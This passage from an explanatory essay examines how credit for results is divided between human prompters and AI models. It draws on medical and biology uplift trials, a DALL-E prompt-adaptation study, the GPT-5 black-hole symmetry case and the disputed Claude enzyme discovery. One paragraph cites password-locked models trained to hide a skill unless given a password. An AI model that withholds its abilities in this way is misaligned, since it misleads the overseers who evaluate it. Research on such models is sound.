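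The developer, not the patient or her doctor, writes such an instruction and can place it ahead of every conversation. As with the wrapper that doubled every prompt, the chatbot and its built-in instruction can count as one system, which asks questions before it advises. A developer who leaves the instruction out is then responsible for some of what goes wrong, even if the user also left something out.

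### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied a much longer task. After four hours of training in using language models, 153 novices spent eight weeks working on a set of laboratory procedures without guidance from the staff. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

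Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with a success rate with models anywhere from about a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times it, so they do not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the low rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

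In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, people with models succeeded at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as often as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main results turned out to be uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

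They suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions can do both. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who exchanged more text with the models did no better than the others. But the models also gave wrong answers to some specific questions, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some manual skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading, even if an expert writes the prompt.

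The laboratory trial cannot have a counterpart to the 94.9%, because a chatbot cannot do physical laboratory work. The trial's results bear directly on a user claim, but the corresponding model claim rests on written benchmarks, which test a different task.

### Assisted users and models in other trials

Developers have since replaced the models in both trials. OpenAI responded to the medical trial by saying that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That may well be true, but Bean and colleagues point out that better medical answers could widen the gap without changing users' results. Current products are also not reliable, even when given a written case. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a recent consumer product,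 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also compared assisted users with models working alone. They gave difficult written and computer-based biology problems to 57 novices, who could use either several leading models from 2025 or only the internet. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models often did better without the novices. On one test of molecular biology, assisted novices scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%.

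Assisted users can therefore gain a great deal from a model even when they perform well below it, though this did not happen in the medical trial. One difference is that these problems were written out, so a novice could give the model the whole query without deciding what was relevant. Much of the loss must then have come later, when people chose between answers. About half of the assisted novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some relied on the models too little.

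The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended problems. But a few participants had found the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The novices could also search the internet and consult several models, whereas each model answered without examples or further help. These resources may have contributed as much to the higher score as the novices themselves did.

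Users with medical training can do much better than Bean and colleagues' participants. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. But training does not guarantee that patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, saw patients with or without help from a model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with help and 2.0% in the other. An adjusted comparison slightly favoured the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare in both groups that even a good model could have done little to reduce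 them.

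## An image-generation experiment that divides a gain between model and prompter

When a company replaces a model with a better one, its users usually get better results, and they may also write different prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from each change.

In December 2023, the researchers asked people recruited online to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each of the 1,893 participants in the final sample saw one of 15 target images, such as an architectural photograph, and had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt. Participants didn't know which they had. The generators didn't retain earlier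 attempts, so each prompt had to work by itself. Participants whose best image ranked in the top fifth got an $8 bonus, twice the basic pay.

To score the copies, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. If $u$ is the list for the target and $v$ the list for the copy, the score is their cosine similarity:

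$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they point further apart. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores. They got consistent results from a second measure that tracks human judgements of similarity more closely.

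Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than participants with DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, although nobody had told them to write more. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same proportion of the text in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

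### Running the prompts again on the other model

The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and vice versa. Let $Y(m,p)$ be the average score when model $m$ receives prompts that people wrote for model $p$. The table gives each score relative to that of DALL-E 2 with the prompts written for it.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
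| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The total gain is the difference between the bottom right and top left cells. Jahani and colleagues divide it by changing the model first and the prompts afterwards:

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{old},\text{old})=\underbrace{[Y(\text{new},\text{old})-Y(\text{old},\text{old})]}_{\text{model effect}}+\underbrace{[Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{new},\text{old})]}_{\text{prompting effect}}$$

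The better model accounted for an estimated 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%, and the way people prompted it accounted for 0.0079, or 48%. The two effects don't add up exactly to the total gain because the researchers estimated all three in separate regressions.

But we could just as well change the prompts first:

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{old},\text{old})=[Y(\text{old},\text{new})-Y(\text{old},\text{old})]+[Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{old},\text{new})]$$

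The prompts now account for 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model accounts for the other 88%. The 12% is very rough, since the 0.0020 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, the same four scores support both "about half" and "hardly any" as answers to how much the prompters contributed.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a target picture has ten details worth copying. The old model can draw only four details from any prompt and ignores the rest, while the new model can draw all ten. People who write for the old model mention six details, and people who write for the new one mention ten. The score is the number of details in the copy:

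| | Prompt with six details | Prompt with ten details |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 4 |
| New model | 6 | 10 |

The total gain is six details. If we upgrade the model first, the score rises from 4 to 6, and the longer prompts then raise it to 10, so we credit the prompts with four of the six. If we lengthen the prompts first, the score stays at 4 until we upgrade the model, so we credit the model with all six.

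The longer prompts are worth four details to the new model and none to the old one. The difference between these values is the interaction:

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{new},\text{old})-Y(\text{old},\text{new})+Y(\text{old},\text{old})=10-6-4+4=4$$

Whichever change comes last gets credit for the whole interaction. If the interaction were zero, the order would make no difference, but in the real experiment it is about 0.0060, more than a third of the gain.

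Jahani and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the two effects may interact in practice. The simple formula they use to introduce the decomposition already has this feature. It sets the quality of the result at

$$Q=1-e^{-\theta s x}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ is the user's skill and $x$ is the effort she puts into prompting. Because the formula multiplies the three, the value of extra effort depends on the model. The formula is less successful as an account of what participants did. A user who pays a cost $k$ for each unit of effort does best by choosing $x=\ln(\theta s/k)/(\theta s)$. If $k$ is small, as the researchers assume, this amount falls when the model improves. With $s=1$ and $k=0.01$, doubling $\theta$ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6. The participants wrote longer prompts for the better model. Length isn't the same as effort, but the measured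 scores are a safer guide than the formula.

One response to the problem of order is to average the shares from both orders, which divides the interaction equally. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. In the example, the model's share is $(2+6)/2=4$ details and the prompts' share is $(4+0)/2=2$. In the real experiment, the model's share is about 70% of the gain and the prompts' share is about 30%.

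Averaging produces shares that add up to the whole gain and don't depend on an arbitrary order. But it doesn't justify splitting the interaction equally, and it can hide facts that matter. If a new model and new prompts each add three points, with or without the other, the average is three points each. It is also three points each if neither adds anything alone but together they add six. A company that upgrades its model and keeps its old prompts gains three points in the first case and nothing in the second.

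A practical question often determines which order to use, without anyone having to decide who deserves the credit. A company that has just switched to DALL-E 3 and is wondering whether to revise its old prompts should look at the gain of 0.0079 from new prompts on DALL-E 3. A company keeping DALL-E 2 should look at the gain of 0.0020 from new prompts on DALL-E 2.

### Rewritten prompts and a task without a target

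Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote for DALL-E 3 did better than those with DALL-E 2, but the automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% confidence interval 40 to 76%). OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts by default, and participants didn't know about it. The researchers read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the wording in ways that didn't suit the task. GPT-4 had received the participant's words but not the target picture, and unlike an optimiser such as GEPA, it had no scores to correct it.

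The rewriting step was the same for everyone in that group, so by Harding and Sharadin's rule we could count it as part of the system. GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 together were worse at copying pictures than DALL-E 3 with most of the rewriting turned off. A second prompter between the user and the model can therefore remove some of what the user contributed.

In 2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more open task. The 1,857 participants in the final sample designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target for comparison, so the researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, judge nearly 21 million pairs of logos and calculated a strength for each logo from its wins and losses.

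DALL-E 3 again produced better results, and people again wrote prompts about 25% longer for it. But here the model effect accounted for 93% of the gain, and the prompting effect, at 7%, was not statistically significant. DALL-E 2 did no better with the prompts written for DALL-E 3, so if the prompts were changed before the model, none of the gain would be attributed to them. The order of the two changes matters much less here because the interaction between model and prompts is small. Automatic rewriting did no measurable harm, perhaps because added detail doesn't spoil a logo the way it spoils a copy of an image.

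These shares are harder to interpret than those for copying. The researchers also asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, but for many briefs the judges disagreed so much that their ratings could not be used as a standard. A participant may have used her longer prompts to get the logo she wanted without making GPT-4.1 nano more likely to pick it. When people copied pictures, success meant matching the target, and their descriptions could bring the result closer to it.

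The gain from the newer model also varied in the copying task, from about 0.022 at the bottom of the score range to about half that at the top. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani and colleagues described this as a larger benefit for less skilled users. In the published version, they refer only to lower and higher results, which is safer because a good prompter may get a low score from an unlucky attempt.

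### A person's ability alone and with a model

To learn about individual prompters, researchers need to observe people working both with and without a model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems both ways. They used item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates both people's ability and the questions' difficulty from the same answers.

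In its simplest form, the probability that person $i$ solves problem $j$ alone is

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\theta_i$ now stands for the person's ability and $b_j$ for the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, she has an even chance. A simple way to extend the equation to work with model $m$ is

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sigma(\kappa_i+a_m-b_j)$$

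where $\kappa_i$ is the person's ability to work with a model and $a_m$ is the model's contribution. These equations illustrate the idea and leave out much of Riedl and Weidmann's framework, which also follows changes from moment to moment within a person's work.

Suppose two people each have $\theta=0$ and face a problem with $b=1$. Alone, each has a 27% chance of solving it. If $\kappa_i+a_m$ is 1 for one of them and 2 for the other, their chances with the model rise to 50% and 73%. A test of their unaided reasoning would not reveal this difference.

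Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, by 23. People who did better alone still did best with a model, but weaker solvers gained more, and the models helped most on hard problems. Both models are now old, so the comparison between people is more interesting than the size of the gains.

People's ability alone was distinct from their ability with a language model. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that treating the two abilities as separate improved expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. The improvement was 50.9, about five times its standard error of 10.2. People with a better theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others know and think, did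 better with a language model but not alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that such people are better at judging what information the model lacks and supplying it. This would also help explain why so many participants in the medical trial left out symptoms. But people with a good theory of mind may also differ from others in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that practising it would make someone a better prompter.

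*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which these methods were designed. The warning applies less to Riedl and Weidmann, whose test-takers were people. But their study included only two models, so it provides little evidence about what makes a model good to work with.

The 29-point gain is measured against the person alone, so it doesn't show that the person improved on the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments and found that people with AI did substantially better than people alone but significantly worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

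A re-analysis of those experiments, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better in studies where participants learned whether they had been right. The people copying pictures had this kind of feedback because each new image appeared on the same screen as the target, but a patient asking for advice usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

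Dividing a gain this way is harder with chatbots. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into conversations between people and two language models. They tested models alone, people alone and people with models, and found that the accuracy of a model working alone did not predict how accurate its users would be. But researchers cannot simply rerun the 7,336 conversations on another model, because a user's second message may correct a mistake that the other model did not make. Rerunning only the opening messages would leave out much of what the user did. Jahani and colleagues avoided this problem by using image generators that did not remember earlier prompts, and they caution that the shares they found may not carry over to text or programming.

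### Contribution and ownership

Neither method measures how much of the ability belongs to people and how much to models. In the equation for work with a model, we could add 1 to every person's $\kappa_i$ and subtract 1 from every model's $a_m$ without changing any predicted probability. The data can show that one person works better with models than another, or that GPT-4o helps more than Llama, but we can only choose by convention how much of the joint success of people and models to credit to people in general.

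The shares in the image experiment have a different limit, because they divide only the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. Dividing the whole score would mean comparing it with having no model or no prompt. Without a model there is no picture, and without a prompt nothing directs the model toward the target, so nearly all of the success would be interaction. Averaging would then give the model and the prompter about half each, however good either was.

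Riedl and Rosas propose to keep the joint part separate. They divide the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

$\mathrm{Red}$ is the information that each source provides on its own, $\mathrm{Un}_1$ is what only the first provides, $\mathrm{Un}_2$ is what only the second provides, and $\mathrm{Syn}$ is what is available only from both together. Suppose a machine is faulty when exactly one of two lights is on. The user can see one light, and the model has data on the other. If each light is on half the time, independently of the other, neither source alone improves on a guess, but together they show whether the machine is faulty. All of the information is synergistic, so none of it can be assigned to the user or the model separately.

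This gives the pair view a reason to leave out a sleeping stranger who joins the group, since he provides no information of any kind about the outcome. The view lacked such a reason in Naumov and Tao's logics, where a group kept its know-how when the stranger joined. Riedl and Rosas also object that comparing people alone with people using AI can't show whether a gain is synergistic or the AI has just taken over the person's work.

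Even a clean measure of joint contribution does not settle whose ability it is. Suppose we compare one of the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained with a model that never had the hidden skill. Only the locked model with the password succeeds, so the four combinations of model and prompt score 0, 0, 0 and 100. Averaging over the two orders in which the locked model and the password can be introduced gives the password half the credit, although the skill is plainly the model's.

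Suppose we compare a model that follows instructions but can't add with UNIFORM, which picks its text at random. We ask each for 23 + 34, with and without the instruction to output 57. UNIFORM almost always fails either way, while the first model fails without the instruction and succeeds with it. The scores are again about 0, 0, 0 and 100, but this time the prompter supplied the answer. Any method that uses only these scores, including Riedl and Rosas's, must treat the two cases alike. Changing only the problem, as in Harding and Sharadin's test, would distinguish them.

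## Scientists who prepare the question

A specialist can sometimes get a right answer from a model by asking an easier question first. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which OpenAI's model contributed to research. In one, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, tested GPT-5 Pro on a problem about rotating black holes that he had recently solved.

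### A warm-up for a black-hole equation

The problem concerns waves around a rotating black hole that don't change with time and look the same all the way round its axis. They obey the equation

$$\partial_r\big[\Delta\,\partial_r\psi\big]+\partial_x\big[(1-x^2)\,\partial_x\psi\big]=0,\qquad \Delta=r^2-2Mr+a^2$$

Here $\psi$ is the strength of the wave, $r$ measures distance from the black hole, and $x$ is the cosine of the angle from the axis. The black hole has mass $M$ and spin $a$. The symbol $\partial_r$ means the rate of change as $r$ varies.

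A symmetry of the equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had found three non-obvious ones, which help explain why a black hole does not respond to a steady tidal pull. The usual way to find such symmetries is to write down a general candidate, work out the conditions it must meet, and solve them. This is laborious near a black hole, where space is curved.

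Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the equation's "Lie point symmetries", the technical name for symmetries of this kind. It replied, wrongly, that there were only trivial ones. He then started a new conversation and asked about the same equation in flat space, with the mass and spin set to zero:

$$\Big(\partial_\rho^2+\partial_z^2+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\partial_\rho\Big)\psi=0$$

In this version, $\rho$ is the distance from the axis and $z$ the height along it. The model got this right, and he repeated the original question in the same conversation.

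| Conversation | Question | Time taken | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black-hole equation | 5 min 13 s | Wrong |
| Second | Flat-space equation | 10 min 27 s | Correct |
| Second | Black-hole equation | 18 min 9 s | Correct |

The easier problem is more closely related to the hard one than it looks. If we define

$$\rho=\sqrt{\Delta\,(1-x^2)},\qquad z=(r-M)\,x$$

the black-hole equation turns into exactly the flat-space equation. Every symmetry of one is therefore a symmetry of the other in different coordinates. For example, sliding a solution along the $z$ axis gives another solution in flat space. In the black hole's coordinates, if $s$ is the distance slid, $r$ and $x$ change at the rates

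$$\frac{dr}{ds}=\frac{x\,\Delta}{D},\qquad \frac{dx}{ds}=\frac{(r-M)(1-x^2)}{D},\qquad D=x^2\Delta+(r-M)^2(1-x^2)$$

This slide is one of the three symmetries the model gave. Calculating from these rates confirms that $z$ grows at rate 1 while $\rho$ stays the same, as a slide along the axis requires.

Lupsasca's prompts contained neither this change of coordinates nor any of the symmetries. He suggests that the model may have found such a map, or may have recognised the pattern in flat space and looked for its curved counterpart. He infers this from the form of the answer, so it is uncertain how the model reached it.

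He did supply both equations, the name of the thing to look for, and the order of the questions. Setting the mass and spin to zero is routine for a physicist, and he could have done it without having solved the problem. The model derived the symmetries in both cases. When it returned to the black hole, its own flat-space answer was also in the conversation, so part of its help came from its own work.

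Lupsasca's knowledge of the answer mattered most after the first attempt. A physicist who didn't know it might have believed the model and given up. The formulas are too intricate for a model to guess in two attempts, so Lupsasca didn't just make a guessing model look knowledgeable by rejecting wrong replies until a right one arrived.

It is less certain that the warm-up made the difference. Lupsasca compares one failure with one success, and the successful run lasted more than three times as long. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and be hard to reproduce. Asking the black-hole question twenty times with the warm-up and twenty times without it would show whether the first run was just unlucky.

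### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Everyone agrees that Lupsasca had the symmetries before GPT-5 did, but in a case from biology, it is disputed who came first. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to a CNN report carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents, copies of the model working on their own, spent 21 hours on the search. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how they gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 and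 wrote reports on the 20 most promising.

One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA next to the gene for one such enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Its scientists then found in the laboratory that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what ART does or has shown that it edits genes.

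In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why a language model might help with such a search. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features that people chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. Experts have to look for those by eye, and there is far too much data for them to check it all. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA sequences directly.

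Reuters described the result more cautiously, saying Claude had "helped discover" the system. Its report, which ran in The Indian Express as *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, adds Anthropic's qualification that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces the enzyme to a 2021 study of a virus called MarsHill, which also described the DNA beside the enzyme's gene. Anthropic's claim to novelty therefore rests on recognising the repeats in that DNA and connecting them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

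Four days after the announcement, The New York Times published a challenge to it, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, The Insider's Russian summary of the Times article, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago. The group used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

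Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biologists had no access to them.

Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work and was not claiming it had done so deliberately. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says its researchers contributed only the first instructions and the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

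Outsiders can't check whether the two findings are the same until Mestre publishes his work. Nobody has established that his material reached the model, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes. Mestre and Anthropic also disagree about how much Anthropic's scientists steered the search.

### Doing the step, reaching it and being first

People arguing about either episode tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the model could do the step, whether it could have reached the step unaided, and who deserves the credit.

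GPT-5 Pro found the black-hole symmetries after the warm-up, which shows that it could do so with that preparation. Replacing $r^2$ with $2r^2$ in $\Delta$ would test how far the skill extends. The change of coordinates given earlier would no longer produce the flat-space equation, so a model that had merely carried the flat-space answers across would go wrong.

For ART, the step was to notice the repeats and see that they mattered. Yoon and colleagues studied a Claude model, Mythos 5, and traced how it noticed the repeats to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests a general skill at spotting repeats. Mestre's worry could still be justified, since a model that had seen his drafts might have been more likely to treat this enzyme as interesting. Researchers could hide artificial repeats beside other genes and see whether the agents report them. If the agents did, Claude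 would have the skill regardless of how this discovery came about.

Whether a model could have reached the step unaided depends on what counts as aid. GPT-5 Pro failed on its one attempt without a warm-up, which is weak evidence that it needed one. Models also need less help as they improve. In another case, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper asks how large the steps can be if no drop may exceed the one before. Its first version guarantees this for steps up to $1/L$, where $L$ measures how sharply the slope can change. Bubeck asked the model to improve the theorem without adding assumptions, and it proved the guarantee up to $1.5/L$. In the paper's second version, humans had already proved it up to $1.75/L$, the best possible value.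 OpenAI's internal models, which could think for several hours, reached that value without seeing the paper.

In the enzyme search, people chose the family of enzymes and the database, and built the software that ran the agents. The agents then decided which leads to pursue. Outside scientists emphasised different parts of this process. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift in a system that takes a broad direction and judges for itself what is interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems do "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They can both be right, because Anthropic says Claude found the repeats without anyone pointing to them, but this doesn't show whether Claude would have thought to search there on its own.

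Being first is a separate question from ability. Lupsasca had already found the symmetries that GPT-5 Pro derived, so it gets no priority for them. Deriving them is still as good a sign of ability as deriving new ones, provided the model had not seen his result. Similarly, Mestre's claim that he found the system first and Anthropic's claim that Claude found it independently could both be true. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a team at Stanford also independently described a comparable but distinct system.

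### The visitor and the striker

Philosophers of knowledge have argued about credit for joint success. On one theory, a person knows something when their belief is true and they deserve credit for getting it right, because they did so through their own ability. In *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007), Jennifer Lackey challenges this theory with the case of Morris, who has just arrived at Chicago's railway station. He asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city extremely well, tells him it is two blocks east, and Morris believes it.

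Morris now knows where the tower is. But he got it right because the stranger knows Chicago, and Morris himself contributed very little. Lackey concludes that Morris has knowledge without deserving credit for it.

A defender could reply that Morris deserves some credit for asking a suitable person and understanding the answer. Lackey thinks this lowers the standard too far. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. She uses good eyesight and ordinary sense, but she doesn't know the time. If Morris did enough to earn credit, the person reading the clock may have done enough too.

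John Greco, one of the theory's defenders, answers with an example from football in *The Nature of Ability and the Purpose of Knowledge* (2007). While the goalkeeper is on the ground, Ted receives a brilliant pass and taps the ball into the net. The pass was more impressive than the shot, but Ted still deserves credit for the goal. He would deserve none if he had not been paying attention and the ball had bounced in off his head. So someone else's excellent work does not cancel a person's credit, provided that person's own abilities are involved in the right way. On this view, Morris and the stranger can both deserve credit.

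If Lupsasca had typed in the three symmetries and asked GPT-5 Pro to repeat them, the model would have been in Morris's position. The warm-up gave it much less. The model still had to get from one set of symmetries to the other, which most people would find difficult.

Here, the answer to Lackey's question about which contribution explains the success depends on the comparison. If we ask why the second conversation succeeded when the first failed, the natural explanation is the warm-up, assuming the first run was not just unlucky. If we ask why GPT-5 Pro succeeded when a weaker model given the same warm-up would have failed, the explanation is the model's skill. Similarly, in the image experiment, how the gain was divided between the two changes depended on their order.

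Greco's reply suits the case better. Lupsasca prepared the question, the model answered it, and both deserve credit. But we can't infer from that credit how much either can do alone. Ted's goal is evidence that he can score into an open net, but not much evidence about whether he could have beaten the defence. Similarly, GPT-5 Pro can deserve credit for the symmetries even if it finds them reliably only after a warm-up.

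Greco later went further in *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), where he treats a speaker who passes on knowledge and the hearer who receives it as acting together, and attributes the success to their joint agency. This is close to the pair view, but it fits prompting less easily, because Lupsasca never told the model that the first problem was preparation for the second. It would fit the enzyme case even less well if Mestre's drafts had reached Claude through its training, because he would then have contributed to the discovery without knowing about it or agreeing to it.

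### Grades of autonomy and records of help

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to report such contributions. The paper also introduces Aletheia, a mathematical agent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia as working in a loop in which it generates, checks and corrects a solution, searching the literature when needed.

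The DeepMind scheme gives each result a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance:

| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| **H**: mainly human work, with secondary help from AI | **0**: negligible novelty |
| **C**: collaboration between people and AI | **1**: minor novelty |
| **A**: essentially autonomous AI work | **2**: publishable research |
| | **3**: major advance |
| | **4**: landmark breakthrough |

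The two scales are independent, so a model can do trivial work autonomously or contribute a little to a great discovery. DeepMind gave an A2 grade to a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia produced the paper's mathematics without human intervention.

Lupsasca's experiment gets a 0 for significance because he already had the result. The letter is harder to choose. He wrote no part of the derivation, which is a reason for an A, but he used mathematical judgement to reject the first answer and to choose an easier problem that brought the model closer to the right answer. C0 therefore seems fairer than A0. The first part of the second conversation could get an A on its own, since the model solved the flat-space problem from a one-line question.

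A single letter doesn't show how the work was divided. C would cover both a model that filled in the details of a mathematician's plan and one that devised the plan and left the details to her. Autonomy also means different things in different schemes. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, reserves its highest level for an agent that runs one experiment after another without waiting for a person. That agent still follows a research plan and rules of good scientific practice, and the researcher reviews its work from time to time. So an agent can run for a long time without interruption because someone gave it good instructions beforehand.

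To make the grades easier to check, the DeepMind researchers also proposed "human-AI interaction cards", which record the important exchanges behind a result. A card for the black-hole case would contain three prompts and their replies, and would show that Lupsasca did not supply the symmetries or the change of coordinates. Other people could then give the same model the same prompts, or test it without the warm-up.

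The prompts alone would not show that Lupsasca knew the answer when he rejected the first reply, or whether he had left out unsuccessful conversations. Bubeck addressed the question of omitted failures in his own case by saying that the gradient-descent paper was the first one he had tried. He also checked the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version. Both facts affect how much his result proves, and neither appears in his prompt.

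The full prompts from the enzyme search could help to settle whether Mestre's preferred explanation is right. If Anthropic's scientists had told the agents to look for repeats, or to concentrate on a particular group of viruses, the prompts would probably show it. But any expert knowledge built into the surrounding software could be missing from the prompts, so the record would need to include that software too. Even a complete record of the search could not establish whether Mestre's drafts had influenced the model before the search began. Someone would have to examine the data Anthropic used to train the model to find that out.

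## Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

The agents in the enzyme search ran inside software that people had built, and it is unclear how much that software contributed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems with puzzles, measured such a contribution for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026. It ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. A harness is the software that builds a model's inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

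ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The score depends on both how far a player gets and how efficiently she acts. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

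### What each harness keeps

In both harnesses, the model receives the state of the game and replies with an action, which the harness carries out before sending back the new state. The harnesses differ in what information from earlier steps the model still has when it chooses its next action.

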